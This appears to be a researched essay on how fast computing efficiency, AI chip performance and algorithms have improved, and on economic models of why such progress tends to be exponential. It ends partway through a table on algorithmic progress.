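Energy efficiency doubled faster in the age of vacuum tubes than it later did in personal computers, so shrinking transistors can't be the whole explanation. Koomey and colleagues argue that designers of tube computers had a strong reason to limit power, because heat made tubes fail and a machine with thousands of them broke down often. They add that the changes that made tubes faster, such as smaller size, lower currents and less capacitance, also saved energy.

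Efficiency then rose even faster while transistors replaced tubes as the switches in computers. Between 1959 and 1961, when both tube and transistor computers were on sale, the least efficient computers used about 100 times as much electricity per computation as the most efficient. Progress slowed afterwards, while engineers still built computers from separate transistors, and sped up again with the microprocessor. The average over 63 years resembles the rate for personal computers because the fast and slow periods happened to balance.

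A broader version of the argument's first step, that the changes engineers made for speed usually saved energy too, does fit the whole six-decade record. Koomey gives this version in his slides. But it doesn't imply any particular rate. Smaller tubes, the switch to transistors and Dennard scaling needn't have produced similar doubling times.

The close fit is also weak evidence that the pace of doubling was steady. Koomey reports an R² of 0.983 for all computers, so a straight line on the logarithmic chart accounts for 98.3 per cent of the variation. But when a quantity grows a trillionfold, even large changes of pace barely affect R². The data contained one such change, which the 2011 paper missed.

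### Why efficiency slowed after 2000

Koomey later found that the doubling time had lengthened to 2.6 years after 2000. At that rate, the machines of 2009 would be about five times less efficient than the old trend predicted. Computers from the same year differed in efficiency by a factor of two or three, so the gap was easy to overlook. AMD's figures for 2008 to 2016 fit the slower trend almost exactly. AI Impacts' *Electrical efficiency of computing* quotes a similar estimate from Koomey and Naffziger of 2.5 years by 2015.

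The cause was voltage. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. Below the threshold it should be off, but a small current still leaks through, and that leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold. How sharply it grows depends on the thermal voltage, which is set by temperature rather than transistor size, so making transistors smaller doesn't help.

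Lowering only the supply voltage saves energy but slows the chip. Lowering the threshold voltage as well wastes more power through leakage. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the best compromise is for leakage to use about 30 per cent as much power as useful switching. From the 0.13-micrometre generation onward, supply voltage fell slowly or not at all. Dennard had noted in 1974 that the thermal voltage would not scale.

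At a constant voltage, the energy per switch falls by a factor of only 1.41 per generation, as the last column of the earlier table shows. With a new generation every two years, efficiency would double every 4 years instead of every 1.33. The measured doubling time of 2.6 years lies between these, as we would expect if voltage still fell a little and designers found savings elsewhere.

After adjusting for differences in manufacturing technology, Horowitz and colleagues found that commercial processors of the previous 20 years differed more than tenfold in the energy they needed per operation. Two slower units working side by side can match one fast unit and use less power, provided the job can be split. Switching off idle parts of a chip also saves power and barely reduces performance. Horowitz and colleagues thought the largest savings come from reformulating the problem or changing the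 algorithm so that the task needs less computation, which can reduce the power it requires by orders of magnitude.

The slowdown also shows a weakness in Koomey's argument. A distant limit leaves room for progress but doesn't determine how quickly it will come. By 2000, efficiency had doubled only about ten of the roughly 36 times that Feynman's estimate allowed, so it could still improve by a factor of more than 100 million. Progress slowed anyway because chip makers reached a limit set by a property of one kind of switch, long before they reached any limit on computers in general.

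### AI chips in 2025 and 2026

Most spending on advanced computing now goes to AI chips, which perform many simple calculations in parallel. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled about every 2 years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40 per cent figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29 per cent a year. An earlier Epoch AI study found doubling times of 2.7 years for general graphics processors and 3.0 years for those used in machine learning. The 2026 overview also says that Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 (2020), which works out to a doubling every 2.5 years.

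These estimates all fall between 2 and 3 years. That is close to Koomey's figure for ordinary computers after 2000, so specialised AI chips have not restored the twentieth-century pace.

Some of the improvement in AI chips also comes from using less precise numbers. Developers found that AI models work well with them, and halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles the calculations a chip can do per second. Common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room to go further. A count of operations per second in 2026 is therefore not quite comparable to one from 2016.

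In its main estimate of price-performance, Epoch AI corrects for this by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each. On that measure, it found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. That is a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

The growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Using only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40 per cent a year, rather than 49 per cent. Both estimates rely on just twelve quarters of data, which include one major change of chip generation. The longer trend since the early 2010s is slower, with performance per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years.

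Chip prices depend on profit margins as well as technology. Nvidia earns a high margin on its chips, while Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. If Nvidia cut its margin or buyers switched to cheaper suppliers, performance per dollar would rise even if the technology didn't improve.

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) is much more optimistic. It extends a chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which starts in 1900, and argues that the doubling time of price-performance has been shrinking, to about 0.93 years by 2023. On this view, studies of recent decades cover only one technology as it matures and leave out the one that will replace it. The history of tubes and transistors gives that argument some support. The post projects a roughly 1,000-fold gain by 2030, compared with about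 10-fold from an ordinary exponential trend.

A former chip designer replied in the comments with figures that suggest progress was slowing. A hundredfold gain in performance per dollar took 6 years up to 2003, the next took 9 years, and the most recent took 11. Later data also support the slower forecast. A 1,000-fold gain in seven years would require growth of about 2.7 times a year. Epoch AI measured about 1.5 times a year, which would give roughly a 16-fold gain over the same period.

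### Better chips and more chips

Much larger growth rates also appear in discussions of AI hardware, but most include the effect of buying more hardware. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), except the one for energy efficiency, which comes from the 2024 estimate.

| Quantity | Factor per year | Doubling time | Reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | 1.4 | 2 years | Better chips |
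| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49 | 1.7 years | Better chips and changes in price |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | 9 months | Better chips and more spending |
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5 | 5.2 months | Better chips, more of them and longer training |

Like Moore's components, the growth in computing power sold splits into two factors, performance per dollar and spending. If performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year and the total grows by a factor of 2.5, spending must grow by a factor of about 1.7. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same period, but the sales data give a similar answer. Spending on the chips that Epoch AI tracked rose from about $39 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to about $60 billion a year later, a factor of 1.6.

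Google's AI chips, called TPUs, are a smaller example. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments by Google's partner Broadcom rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled. The average chip was therefore about 1.2 times as powerful, and most of the increase came from shipping more chips.

Buying more chips raises electricity use, but improving them doesn't necessarily do so. Koomey and colleagues found that the efficiency and performance of personal computers grew at about the same rate, so each machine's power use at full load stayed about the same. They therefore expected total electricity use at full load to follow the number of PCs, which doubled about every three years between 1980 and 2008. But for AI, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the power needed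 to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, even though each new generation of chips does more work per watt.

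## Why would advances arrive at a steady percentage rate?

Dennard's rules give the gain from each new generation of chips, but they don't explain why a new generation arrived every two or three years. The timing of algorithmic advances also needs explaining, because advances that each halve the work produce steady exponential growth only if they arrive at regular intervals.

### Progress that feeds on itself

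orthonormal (2011), in *Why are certain trends so precisely exponential?*, wondered how American economic output could have stayed so close to growth of 3.5 per cent a year since the Civil War, through wars, new taxes and the rise and fall of whole industries. Moore's law looked just as steady. A commenter replied with an argument of Ray Kurzweil's: engineers design each generation of computers with the help of the last, so better computers speed up their own improvement.

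Feedback of this kind produces exponential growth only if the speed of progress rises in exact proportion to performance. In every row of the table, performance starts at 1 and initially grows at a percentage rate that would double it in a year if the rate held steady. The rows differ only in how much progress speeds up as performance rises.

| Effect of quadrupling performance on the speed of progress | Performance after 10 years |
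|---|---|
| Doubles it | 20 |
| Quadruples it | 1,024 |
| Makes it 8 times as fast | Infinite before the end of year 3 |

Only the middle row is exponential, and engineers' use of computers to design computers is no reason to expect exponential growth. If designers spend much of their time on work that computers can't speed up, faster computers will speed up design less, just as the part of a program that can't be sped up limits its overall speedup under Amdahl's law.

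Another commenter pointed out that under pure feedback, losses from bad luck would be permanent. An industry that lost a year to a disaster would resume growing from a lower level and stay below its old trend line on the logarithmic chart. Over time, such shocks would add up to a random walk. But American output returned to its old trend line after the Great Depression.

VipulNaik suggests that the feedback may lie in a hidden quantity that drives the visible one. If population drives output, a slump in output that doesn't affect population needn't have a lasting effect. The two can also grow at different rates. If output were proportional to the square of population, 10 per cent growth in population would give 21 per cent growth in output. For computing, an obvious candidate for the hidden quantity is the number of people working on it.

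Not every trend returns to its line, though. Koomey's doubling time lengthened after 2000, and in 2011 a commenter noted that two other trends had changed abruptly within five years: single-processor speed had almost stopped improving, and DNA sequencing had begun improving much faster. Another warned that people who collect examples of precise exponentials tend to overlook the many trends that aren't precisely exponential.

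### Improving one factor after another

VipulNaik also has an explanation that needs no feedback. If a program's running time is a product of several factors, programmers can reduce them one at a time. Growth is then exponential as long as the best cut available each year is about the same percentage, whichever factor it affects.

VipulNaik doubts that real gains would stay so steady. If programmers can improve one factor this year and another next year, they could perhaps improve both at once with more money. The argument can therefore explain roughly exponential growth, but not a very precise trend.

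Progress also follows a straighter line on a logarithmic chart when it comes from many small advances rather than a few large ones. Suppose advances arrive at random, and the average number in a decade gives a 1,024-fold gain. If that average is five advances that each quadruple performance, a decade could easily bring only three, for a 64-fold gain, or seven, for a 16,384-fold gain. If the average is instead 100 advances of about 7 per cent each, a typical decade brings between 90 and 110, for a gain of between about 500-fold and 2,000-fold.

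One commenter on orthonormal's post suggests that hardware might improve in many modest steps because engineers avoid changing too much at once, so they tend to make the next ship or bridge 20 or 50 per cent larger than the last record holder. That would explain why the steps are similar in percentage terms, but not how often engineers take them. Averaging over many steps also can't keep a trend steady if each step is harder to find than the last.

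### Searching at random

The economist John Muth modelled a search in which each improvement is harder to find than the last. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) describes and extends his model. In its simplest form, engineers try random designs for a single component and keep the cheapest one found so far. Each design's cost is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

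After t attempts, the average cost of the best design is 1 / (1 + t). It is 0.1 after 9 attempts, 0.01 after 99 and 0.001 after 999. A successful attempt halves the cost on average. But the chance that a random design beats the current one equals the current cost, so each success also halves the chance of another. Each advance multiplies performance by about 2 and takes about twice as many attempts to find as the last. Performance, the inverse of cost, therefore grows linearly with the number of attempts.

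McNerney and colleagues then consider a technology with many components that affect one another. If engineers replace a car's engine, for instance, they may also have to change the gearbox and the cooling system. In the model, engineers pick a component at random and draw new costs for it and for every component it affects. They accept the change only if the total cost of that group falls. After many attempts, the cost of the whole technology follows a power law:

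cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd)).

Here d is the number of components that a change affects, including the one the engineers picked, and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. If a low cost limit is halved, the share of possible designs that fall below it drops to half its previous value when γ is 1, and to a quarter when γ is 2.

The parameters γ and d both slow progress because several things must go right at once for a change to be an improvement. If γ = 1 and d = 3, halving the cost makes the next improvement 8 (2³) times as rare.

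| γ × d | Total attempts needed to halve the cost | Cost left after doubling total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times as many | 71% |
| 3 | 8 times as many | 79% |
| 6 | 64 times as many | 89% |

The third row resembles the common finding that manufacturing costs fall by about 20 per cent each time cumulative production doubles. The total number of components doesn't affect the exponent, so a large technology can improve as quickly as a small one if its parts are equally independent.

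In most real designs, components differ in how many others they affect. The components that are hardest to improve then come to account for most of the cost, much as the unimproved part of a program comes to account for most of its running time. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven components. When four components tied as the slowest to improve, the total cost fell fairly smoothly. When one was much slower than the rest, the cost barely changed for long periods, then dropped sharply when that component improved. The same kind of search can therefore produce smooth or erratic progress, depending on the design.

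The model assumes that designers search at random, which real engineers don't do, and that the connections between a technology's parts stay fixed. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who uses science and experience should do better than random search, and that people often improve a technology by changing how its parts connect.

### From attempts to years

If performance follows a power law in the total number of attempts, it grows exponentially over time only when that total does. Suppose γd is 3, so that performance rises with the cube root of the total. The table compares engineers who make 1,000 attempts every year with engineers whose total starts at 1,000 and doubles every year.

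| Performance | Year, with 1,000 attempts every year | Year, if total attempts double every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 8 | 4 |
| 40 | 64 | 7 |
| 80 | 512 | 10 |

If effort stays constant, each doubling of performance takes eight times as long as the last, but if effort grows exponentially, performance doubles every three years.

Devendra Sahal had made the general argument for production. Theodore Wright had found in 1936 that the cost of aircraft fell as a power of the number built. If x is cumulative production, this means that cost is proportional to x^(−w) for some constant w. If production also grows exponentially, x is proportional to e^(gt), where g is its growth rate. Putting the second expression into the first gives

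cost ∝ e^(−wgt),

so cost falls exponentially in time at the rate m = w × g.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested this on 62 technologies, using records that covered 10 to 39 years. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured value of w was close to m/g, as Sahal's argument requires. They also chose various past dates and forecast later costs using only the data from before each date. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but an exponential trend in time did nearly as well. Information technologies improved faster than most but followed the same kind of curve as the others.

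If production stopped growing, Wright's law implies that progress would slow down, while an exponential trend in time would continue. Nagy and colleagues had little data that could distinguish the two laws, because production in their database rarely fell much. It is also unclear how much higher production causes lower prices, since lower prices also lead people to buy more.

For algorithms, research spending and the number of researchers are better measures of effort than production, though neither counts attempts directly. Production isn't a usable measure because copying a sorting method costs almost nothing, so the number of copies in use doesn't show how many alternatives programmers tried.

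### Combining existing ideas

In the random-search model, each attempt starts afresh. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, instead model inventors as combining old ideas to produce new ones. Suppose that once a year inventors divide all their ideas into pairs, and a quarter of the pairs each yield a new idea. There are half as many pairs as ideas, so the stock grows by an eighth, or 12.5 per cent, every year.

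The growth is exponential because the number of attempts rises with the stock of ideas. Inventors with 10 ideas try 5 pairs a year, and inventors with 1,000 ideas try 500. If they had time for only 5 pairs a year no matter how many ideas they had, they would gain an average of 1.25 ideas a year, and growth would be linear. As with Sahal's argument, the result depends on growing effort.

Combinations can also run out. If inventors start with ten basic ideas and use each at most once in any combination, there are only 2^10 − 1, or 1,023, possibilities. If the number they have found grows from ten by 12.5 per cent a year, they would exhaust the possibilities in about 39 years. Each new basic idea roughly doubles the number of possibilities, so an occasional scientific discovery could keep the process going for much longer.

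All technologies in the model draw on the same stock of ideas, but they improve at different rates:

rate of improvement = K × A / d.

K is the growth rate of the stock of ideas. d is the number of components that a change affects, as in the model of McNerney and colleagues. A is the percentage by which performance improves when engineers change a key dimension of the design by 1 per cent.

For chips, A is 3, because under Dennard's rules halving every dimension of the circuits gives 2³, or 8, times as many switches per second from the same area. A furnace's capacity grows with its volume and its cost grows roughly with the area of its walls, so capacity per dollar rises in proportion to its width and A is 1. If a typical change affected two components in a chip and four in a furnace, the chip would improve six times as fast from the same stock of ideas.

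There is also a physical reason to expect a lower d for chips. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argued that chip designers can isolate components from one another because the signals between them carry very little power. In machines that handle a lot of power, such as aircraft, side effects like heat are also strong, and designers spend much of their time controlling them.

To test the role of d, Basnet and Magee studied 27 technologies whose performance had improved by 3 to 65 per cent a year. In the 100 most-cited patents for each, they counted six words that tend to appear where inventors describe one part interfering with another, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". Technologies with fewer of these words per 100,000 tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so word frequency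 accounted for just under a third of the variation in rates. In 20 random selections of 14 technologies, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81.

Word counts are a crude measure of how components interact, and the study didn't measure A. Its results support the claim that complicated connections slow a technology's improvement, but it didn't test whether combining ideas makes the number of ideas grow exponentially.

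### Roadmaps

For many years the semiconductor industry published a roadmap that set out what chips should achieve and when, so some people regard Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. VipulNaik objects that a roadmap can't be the basic reason for exponential growth, because if companies could meet any target they set, they could have planned for faster growth.

A roadmap could still make an uneven trend smoother. Chip manufacturers have to plan factories and order materials before they know what research companies will deliver. An industry-wide forecast lets them plan without relying on any one research company. Research companies then have a reason to stay close to the forecast, because one that falls behind loses business to rivals, and one that gets far ahead has spent extra money on technology that no factory is ready to use. VipulNaik calls this account highly speculative.

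A commenter on orthonormal's post suggested more simply that Intel works to maintain the trend. orthonormal replied that a company that deliberately held back, or spent more than the pace was worth, would leave an opening for a competitor. Coordination also failed to keep improvements in energy efficiency from slowing after 2000.

Algorithmic progress depends less on a common timetable than progress in chips does. A programmer who finds a method twice as fast as expected can often use it on existing machines without waiting for a factory. If roadmaps do smooth progress in chips, algorithmic progress should be more uneven.

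### One technology replacing another

A single technology often improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, so its performance over time forms an S-shaped curve. If engineers move to a new technology whenever the old one slows down, these curves together can look like one long exponential.

Suppose each technology improves about 1,000-fold before it levels off, and a successor takes over every 15 years. Over several generations, performance doubles every 1.5 years on average. If the next successor takes 30 years, the doubling time rises to 3 years. Replacement can therefore explain why growth continues past the limits of one technology, but the long-run rate is steady only if successors arrive regularly and offer similar gains.

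Companies have some influence over when advances arrive. As the existing technology yields smaller gains, they have more reason to fund an alternative, which makes a long pause in progress less likely. But spending can't guarantee that a good alternative exists. The history of computers fits this partial influence, since the pace of efficiency gains changed with each move from tubes to transistors to microprocessors.

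### More researchers for each doubling

Several of these explanations work only if research effort grows, and there is evidence that it did for chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats the growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. It reports that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the doubling time stayed the same, productivity per researcher must have fallen by the same factor. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the annual decline as about 6.8 per cent, which compounds to a factor of 18 in roughly 40 years.

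Bloom and colleagues conclude that exponential growth came from large increases in research effort, which made up for falling productivity. Economists often describe this balance with an equation for how quickly technology improves:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β).

- A is the level of technology, such as the density of chips, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
- R is the amount of research effort.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
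- λ measures how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast.
- β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0, the same effort always produces the same percentage growth. If it is above 0, a given percentage gain takes more effort as technology advances.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of growth, δ × R^λ / A^β. This rate stays constant as A rises only if R^λ grows at the same percentage rate as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of technology.

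Over 40 years, a doubling every two years makes 20 doublings, or a millionfold increase in density. An 18-fold increase in researchers is only about four doublings. If researchers didn't duplicate one another's work, these figures imply that β was about 0.2. With that value, the equation gives an estimate that density would have risen about 700-fold, or between nine and ten doublings, if the number of researchers had stayed at its early-1970s level.

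The same data could also be explained by extra researchers barely affecting the pace, so that λ was close to 0. The industry could then have hired 18 times as many people without speeding up, and productivity per researcher would have fallen even if ideas were no harder to find. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that Bloom and colleagues' conclusion requires λ to be well above 0, which their data don't establish, so accepting the conclusion requires some independent reason.

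A steady trend alone can't show whether the pace of progress depends on research effort. A sharp rise or fall in effort, with other conditions unchanged, would be more informative, because the pace would change only if effort mattered.

### Enough combinations to offset harder ideas

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) shows how growth could stay exponential even if very good ideas are extremely rare. It compares ideas to recipes. Researchers learn how productive a recipe is only by evaluating it, and the economy uses the best one found so far.

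How quickly the best recipe improves depends on how rare very good recipes are. In Muth's model, designs twice as good as the current best are half as common, so twice as many attempts give twice the performance. Many probability distributions, including the normal distribution that describes people's heights, have much thinner tails, so exceptional values are far rarer. If the chance that a recipe's productivity exceeds x is e^(−x), the best of 1,000 recipes will have a productivity of about 7, and the best of a million only about 14. The best recipe's productivity would then grow only linearly, even if researchers evaluated exponentially more recipes each year.

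However, the number of recipes can grow much faster than that. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes.

| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Productivity of the best, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 7 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 14 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 28 |
| 80 | about 1 trillion trillion | 55 |

Doubling the number of ingredients doubles the productivity of the best recipe, because the enormous number of combinations makes up for the rarity of good ones. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does productivity.

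The result depends on the shape of the distribution. If the tails were somewhat thicker, the percentage growth rate would keep rising, and if they were even thinner, growth would be linear despite all the combinations. Each good idea in the model brings only a small gain, so exponential growth requires a growing number of them per year. In support of this, Jones notes that the number of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers per year has risen substantially. In a rival model by Samuel Kortum, where good ideas are more common and bring larger gains, the number per year would stay constant.

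Jones's model optimistically assumes that when researchers add a forty-first ingredient, they learn the value of another trillion recipes. The economist George Akerlof is said to have remarked that most combinations must be like chicken ice cream. In practice, researchers still have to find out which ones are useful.

Steady growth in Jones's model also requires a growing number of researchers. The number of ingredients follows the same kind of equation as technology did above, with φ in place of 1 − β. φ is positive if existing knowledge helps researchers find more, and negative if they have already used up the easiest finds. Jones assumes that φ is below 1, so the long-run growth rate of ingredients is λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of the number of researchers. If λ is 1 and φ is 0.5, for example, 1 per cent more researchers each year would support 2 per cent annual growth in ingredients.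 If the number of researchers stayed constant, the percentage growth rate of ingredients would gradually fall towards zero.

### Could AI research sustain itself on fixed hardware?

AI systems can now do some of the work of AI researchers, so research effort could grow without more people. A more efficient method lets the same chips run more of these systems, which can then look for further improvements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether this feedback could make progress accelerate with a fixed number of chips and human researchers.

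Tadepalli's answer depends on the efficiency returns, which are the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Efficiency here means how much research work AI can do per unit of compute on the tasks it can perform.

If the ratio is exactly 1, then when total research doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research work per year. The next doubling of the total requires twice as much work, so it takes the same time as the last, and progress continues at a steady percentage rate. If the ratio is above 1, the capacity to do research grows faster than the work needed for the next doubling, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If it is below 1, each takes longer.

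The table shows the effect for several values, assuming that AI systems don't duplicate one another's work and that nothing else holds them back. The first doubling takes one year in every case.

| Efficiency returns | Research capacity after one doubling of total research | Time for the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.4 times as large | 31 years |
| 0.83 | 1.8 times as large | 2.9 years |
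| 1 | 2 times as large | 1 year |
| 1.07 | 2.1 times as large | 7.8 months |
| 2.52 | 5.7 times as large | 40 minutes |

Tadepalli's central estimate, 1.07 (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52), is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff at leading AI companies. Efficiency doubled about every 9.0 months and staff about every 9.7 months, and 9.7 / 9.0 is about 1.07. The other value in the table, 0.83, is Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's estimate for computer chess. No real research programme could reach the 40-minute doubling in the last row, because experiments take time.

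Tadepalli's model depends on more than efficiency. AI must also take over research tasks quickly enough, because the tasks left to human researchers eventually limit the pace of the whole process. Tadepalli measures this with a second ratio, the capability returns, which must also exceed 1. The central estimate is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate relies on the length of task that AI systems can complete, which has recently doubled about every 131 days.

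Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, varying the uncertain inputs across ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56 per cent of the simulations, capability returns in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. Progress kept accelerating when both exceeded 1. Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent figure depends on those ranges and isn't the probability of such an acceleration.

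The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency has been improving. The four estimates that Tadepalli combines range from 9 per cent growth to more than a tripling each year. Used alone, the lowest estimate would give efficiency returns of about 0.1 and the highest about 1.4. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced a lasting acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

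The calculation also assumes that research effort and technology both grew at constant percentage rates over the period. The data cover only a few years, and the periods don't match, since the staff figures begin in late 2022 and the main efficiency estimate runs from April 2024 to November 2025.

A more serious problem is that AI companies also bought far more computing power for experiments during this time. If those experiments produced part of the gain, the calculation overstates the researchers' contribution. Tadepalli's highest figure for the growth of research effort includes experimental compute, and using it would reduce the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80. With returns of 0.80, progress on fixed hardware would slow down.

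## How do algorithmic gains compare with hardware gains in ordinary computing?

Researchers can separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power more easily in ordinary computing than in AI research, because many old programs still run. They can time an old program and a new one on the same machine, so any difference in speed comes from the software.

### The 43-million-fold speed-up

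The most quoted comparison concerns a production-planning problem. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that the problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. insideHPC's *When Better Code Beats Moore's Law* (2011), citing a New York Times article, repeats the council's breakdown of this 43-million-fold speedup into a factor of roughly 1,000 from faster processors and 43,000 from better algorithms.

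The council took these numbers from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. The timings behind them appear in slides by Robert Bixby, who founded the companies behind CPLEX and Gurobi, two leading solvers (programs for problems such as linear programming). The planning model had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Bixby (2015) reports in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* that the 1988 version of CPLEX, started in November 2002 on a Pentium 4 computer, took 29.8 days. On the same type of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds.

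The arithmetic is right. Dividing 29.8 days by 59.1 seconds gives about 43,500, and a thousandfold gain from hardware raises that to about 43 million. But nobody timed the 1988 program on a 1988 computer. The figure of 82 years comes from multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, on the assumption that the general improvement in hardware applies to this model.

A single model is also weak evidence about other problems. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, judges that this one was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups", and Bixby's other results support that. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, reports that across a set of test models, algorithms gave an average speedup of 3,300-fold between 1988 and 2004, and machines gave 1,600-fold. The planning model therefore gained about 13 times as much from algorithms as the average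 model did. On average, algorithmic performance doubled 11.7 times in those 16 years and hardware performance doubled 10.6 times, so the two grew at nearly the same rate.

### Why solvers had so much to improve

The standard method for linear programming is the simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947. It starts at a corner of the range of allowed plans, keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner, and stops when no neighbour is better. Its running time is the number of moves multiplied by the time per move.

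Better rules for choosing the next corner reduced the number of moves. Most of the numbers in a large model are zeros, and skipping them in calculations made each move faster. Programmers also made solvers simplify a model before starting, which can reduce both the number of moves and the time each one takes.

Specialists in the mid-1980s thought the simplex method had little room left for improvement. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a rival method that moves through the interior of the range of allowed solutions instead of along its edge. Bixby credits this work with reviving interest in the simplex method too. Solvers now offer two versions of simplex as well as the interior approach, called the barrier method, and the best choice varies widely from model to model. For one model in Grötschel (2013), *Solving Linear Programs*, the original version of simplex took 31 seconds, while the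 barrier method had not finished after 10,069 seconds. For another, the barrier method was about four times as fast as simplex.

Many real problems also require whole-number answers, since an airline can't buy half an aircraft. A solver first drops this requirement. If the answer is 3.5 aircraft, it splits the problem into one case with at most 3 and another with at least 4, solves each as a linear program, and splits again where necessary. Faster linear programming speeds up the whole search, and extra constraints that rule out fractional answers reduce the number of cases. Bixby reports that solving one supply-chain model with CPLEX took 489,870 cases in 1997 and 12 in 2007.

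Much of the theory behind these constraints dates from the 1950s to the 1980s, but commercial solvers made little use of it until 1998. Software speed can therefore jump decades after someone had the underlying idea.

### Solvers from 2001 to 2020

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) made a more careful comparison in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They ran solvers from about 2001 and about 2020 on the same computer, using the fastest solver from each period for each problem. To estimate the gain from hardware, they ran the old solvers on both a Pentium III and the newer computer.

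| Problem type | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 9 | 20 | 180 |
| With some whole-number variables | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |

Hardware thus contributed more than algorithms to the gains in linear programming, but less to the gains on problems with whole-number variables. Some of the gain that the study counts as algorithmic also depends on newer hardware, because the new solvers could use up to eight processor cores and most of the old ones could use only one.

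The averages include only problems that both the old and new solvers could solve within 24 hours, which for whole-number problems was 105 out of 339. In the newest collection of test problems, the old solvers all failed on 149 out of 240, even with a day on a modern computer, but the new solvers typically solved these in under two minutes. Koch and colleagues regard this as the most impressive progress, but the speed-up can't be calculated because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken.

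A study that insists on a single number can get almost any result, as Koch and colleagues show for that collection.

| Time counted for each unsolved problem | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1 hour, the time limit | 37 |
| 24 hours, the time limit | 335 |
| 10 times a 24-hour limit | 1,647 |
| 100 times a 24-hour limit | 8,125 |

Unsolved problems may also explain a disagreement about earlier solvers. Bixby multiplied the gains from each version of CPLEX to the next and calculated a 29,530-fold gain between the 1991 and 2007 versions. According to Koch and colleagues, Andrea Lodi compared the first and last versions directly, on what appears to be the same library of models, and found only a 68-fold gain. The 1991 version solved just 15 per cent of the models within the time limit, so the direct comparison cut most of its running times short. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural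 Networks* (2020) notes that such limits make old solvers look better than they were, but also that Bixby headed a solver company and so had an incentive to show large gains.

Algorithmic progress in linear programming slowed after 2004. Algorithms improved speed by an average of 66 per cent a year from 1988 to 2004 in Bixby's tests, but by only 12 per cent a year from 2001 to 2020 in tests by Koch and colleagues. The two sets of tests used different problems, but Bixby and Grötschel also reported little progress after 2004. Work on graphics processors, which no leading solver used in 2020, may quicken progress again. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes continuing gains from them in linear programming. It puts the total speed-up for whole-number problems since the early 2000s at between 1,000-fold and a millionfold, including gains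 from hardware.

### Grace's six domains

Grace looked beyond solvers and estimated that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as hardware in many of the areas studied. This similarity prompted a post on the blog Overcoming Bias about why such different kinds of work should progress at similar rates.

| Domain | Progress | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (satisfiability) | 5 to 15% a year in competitions | All, since hardware was fixed |
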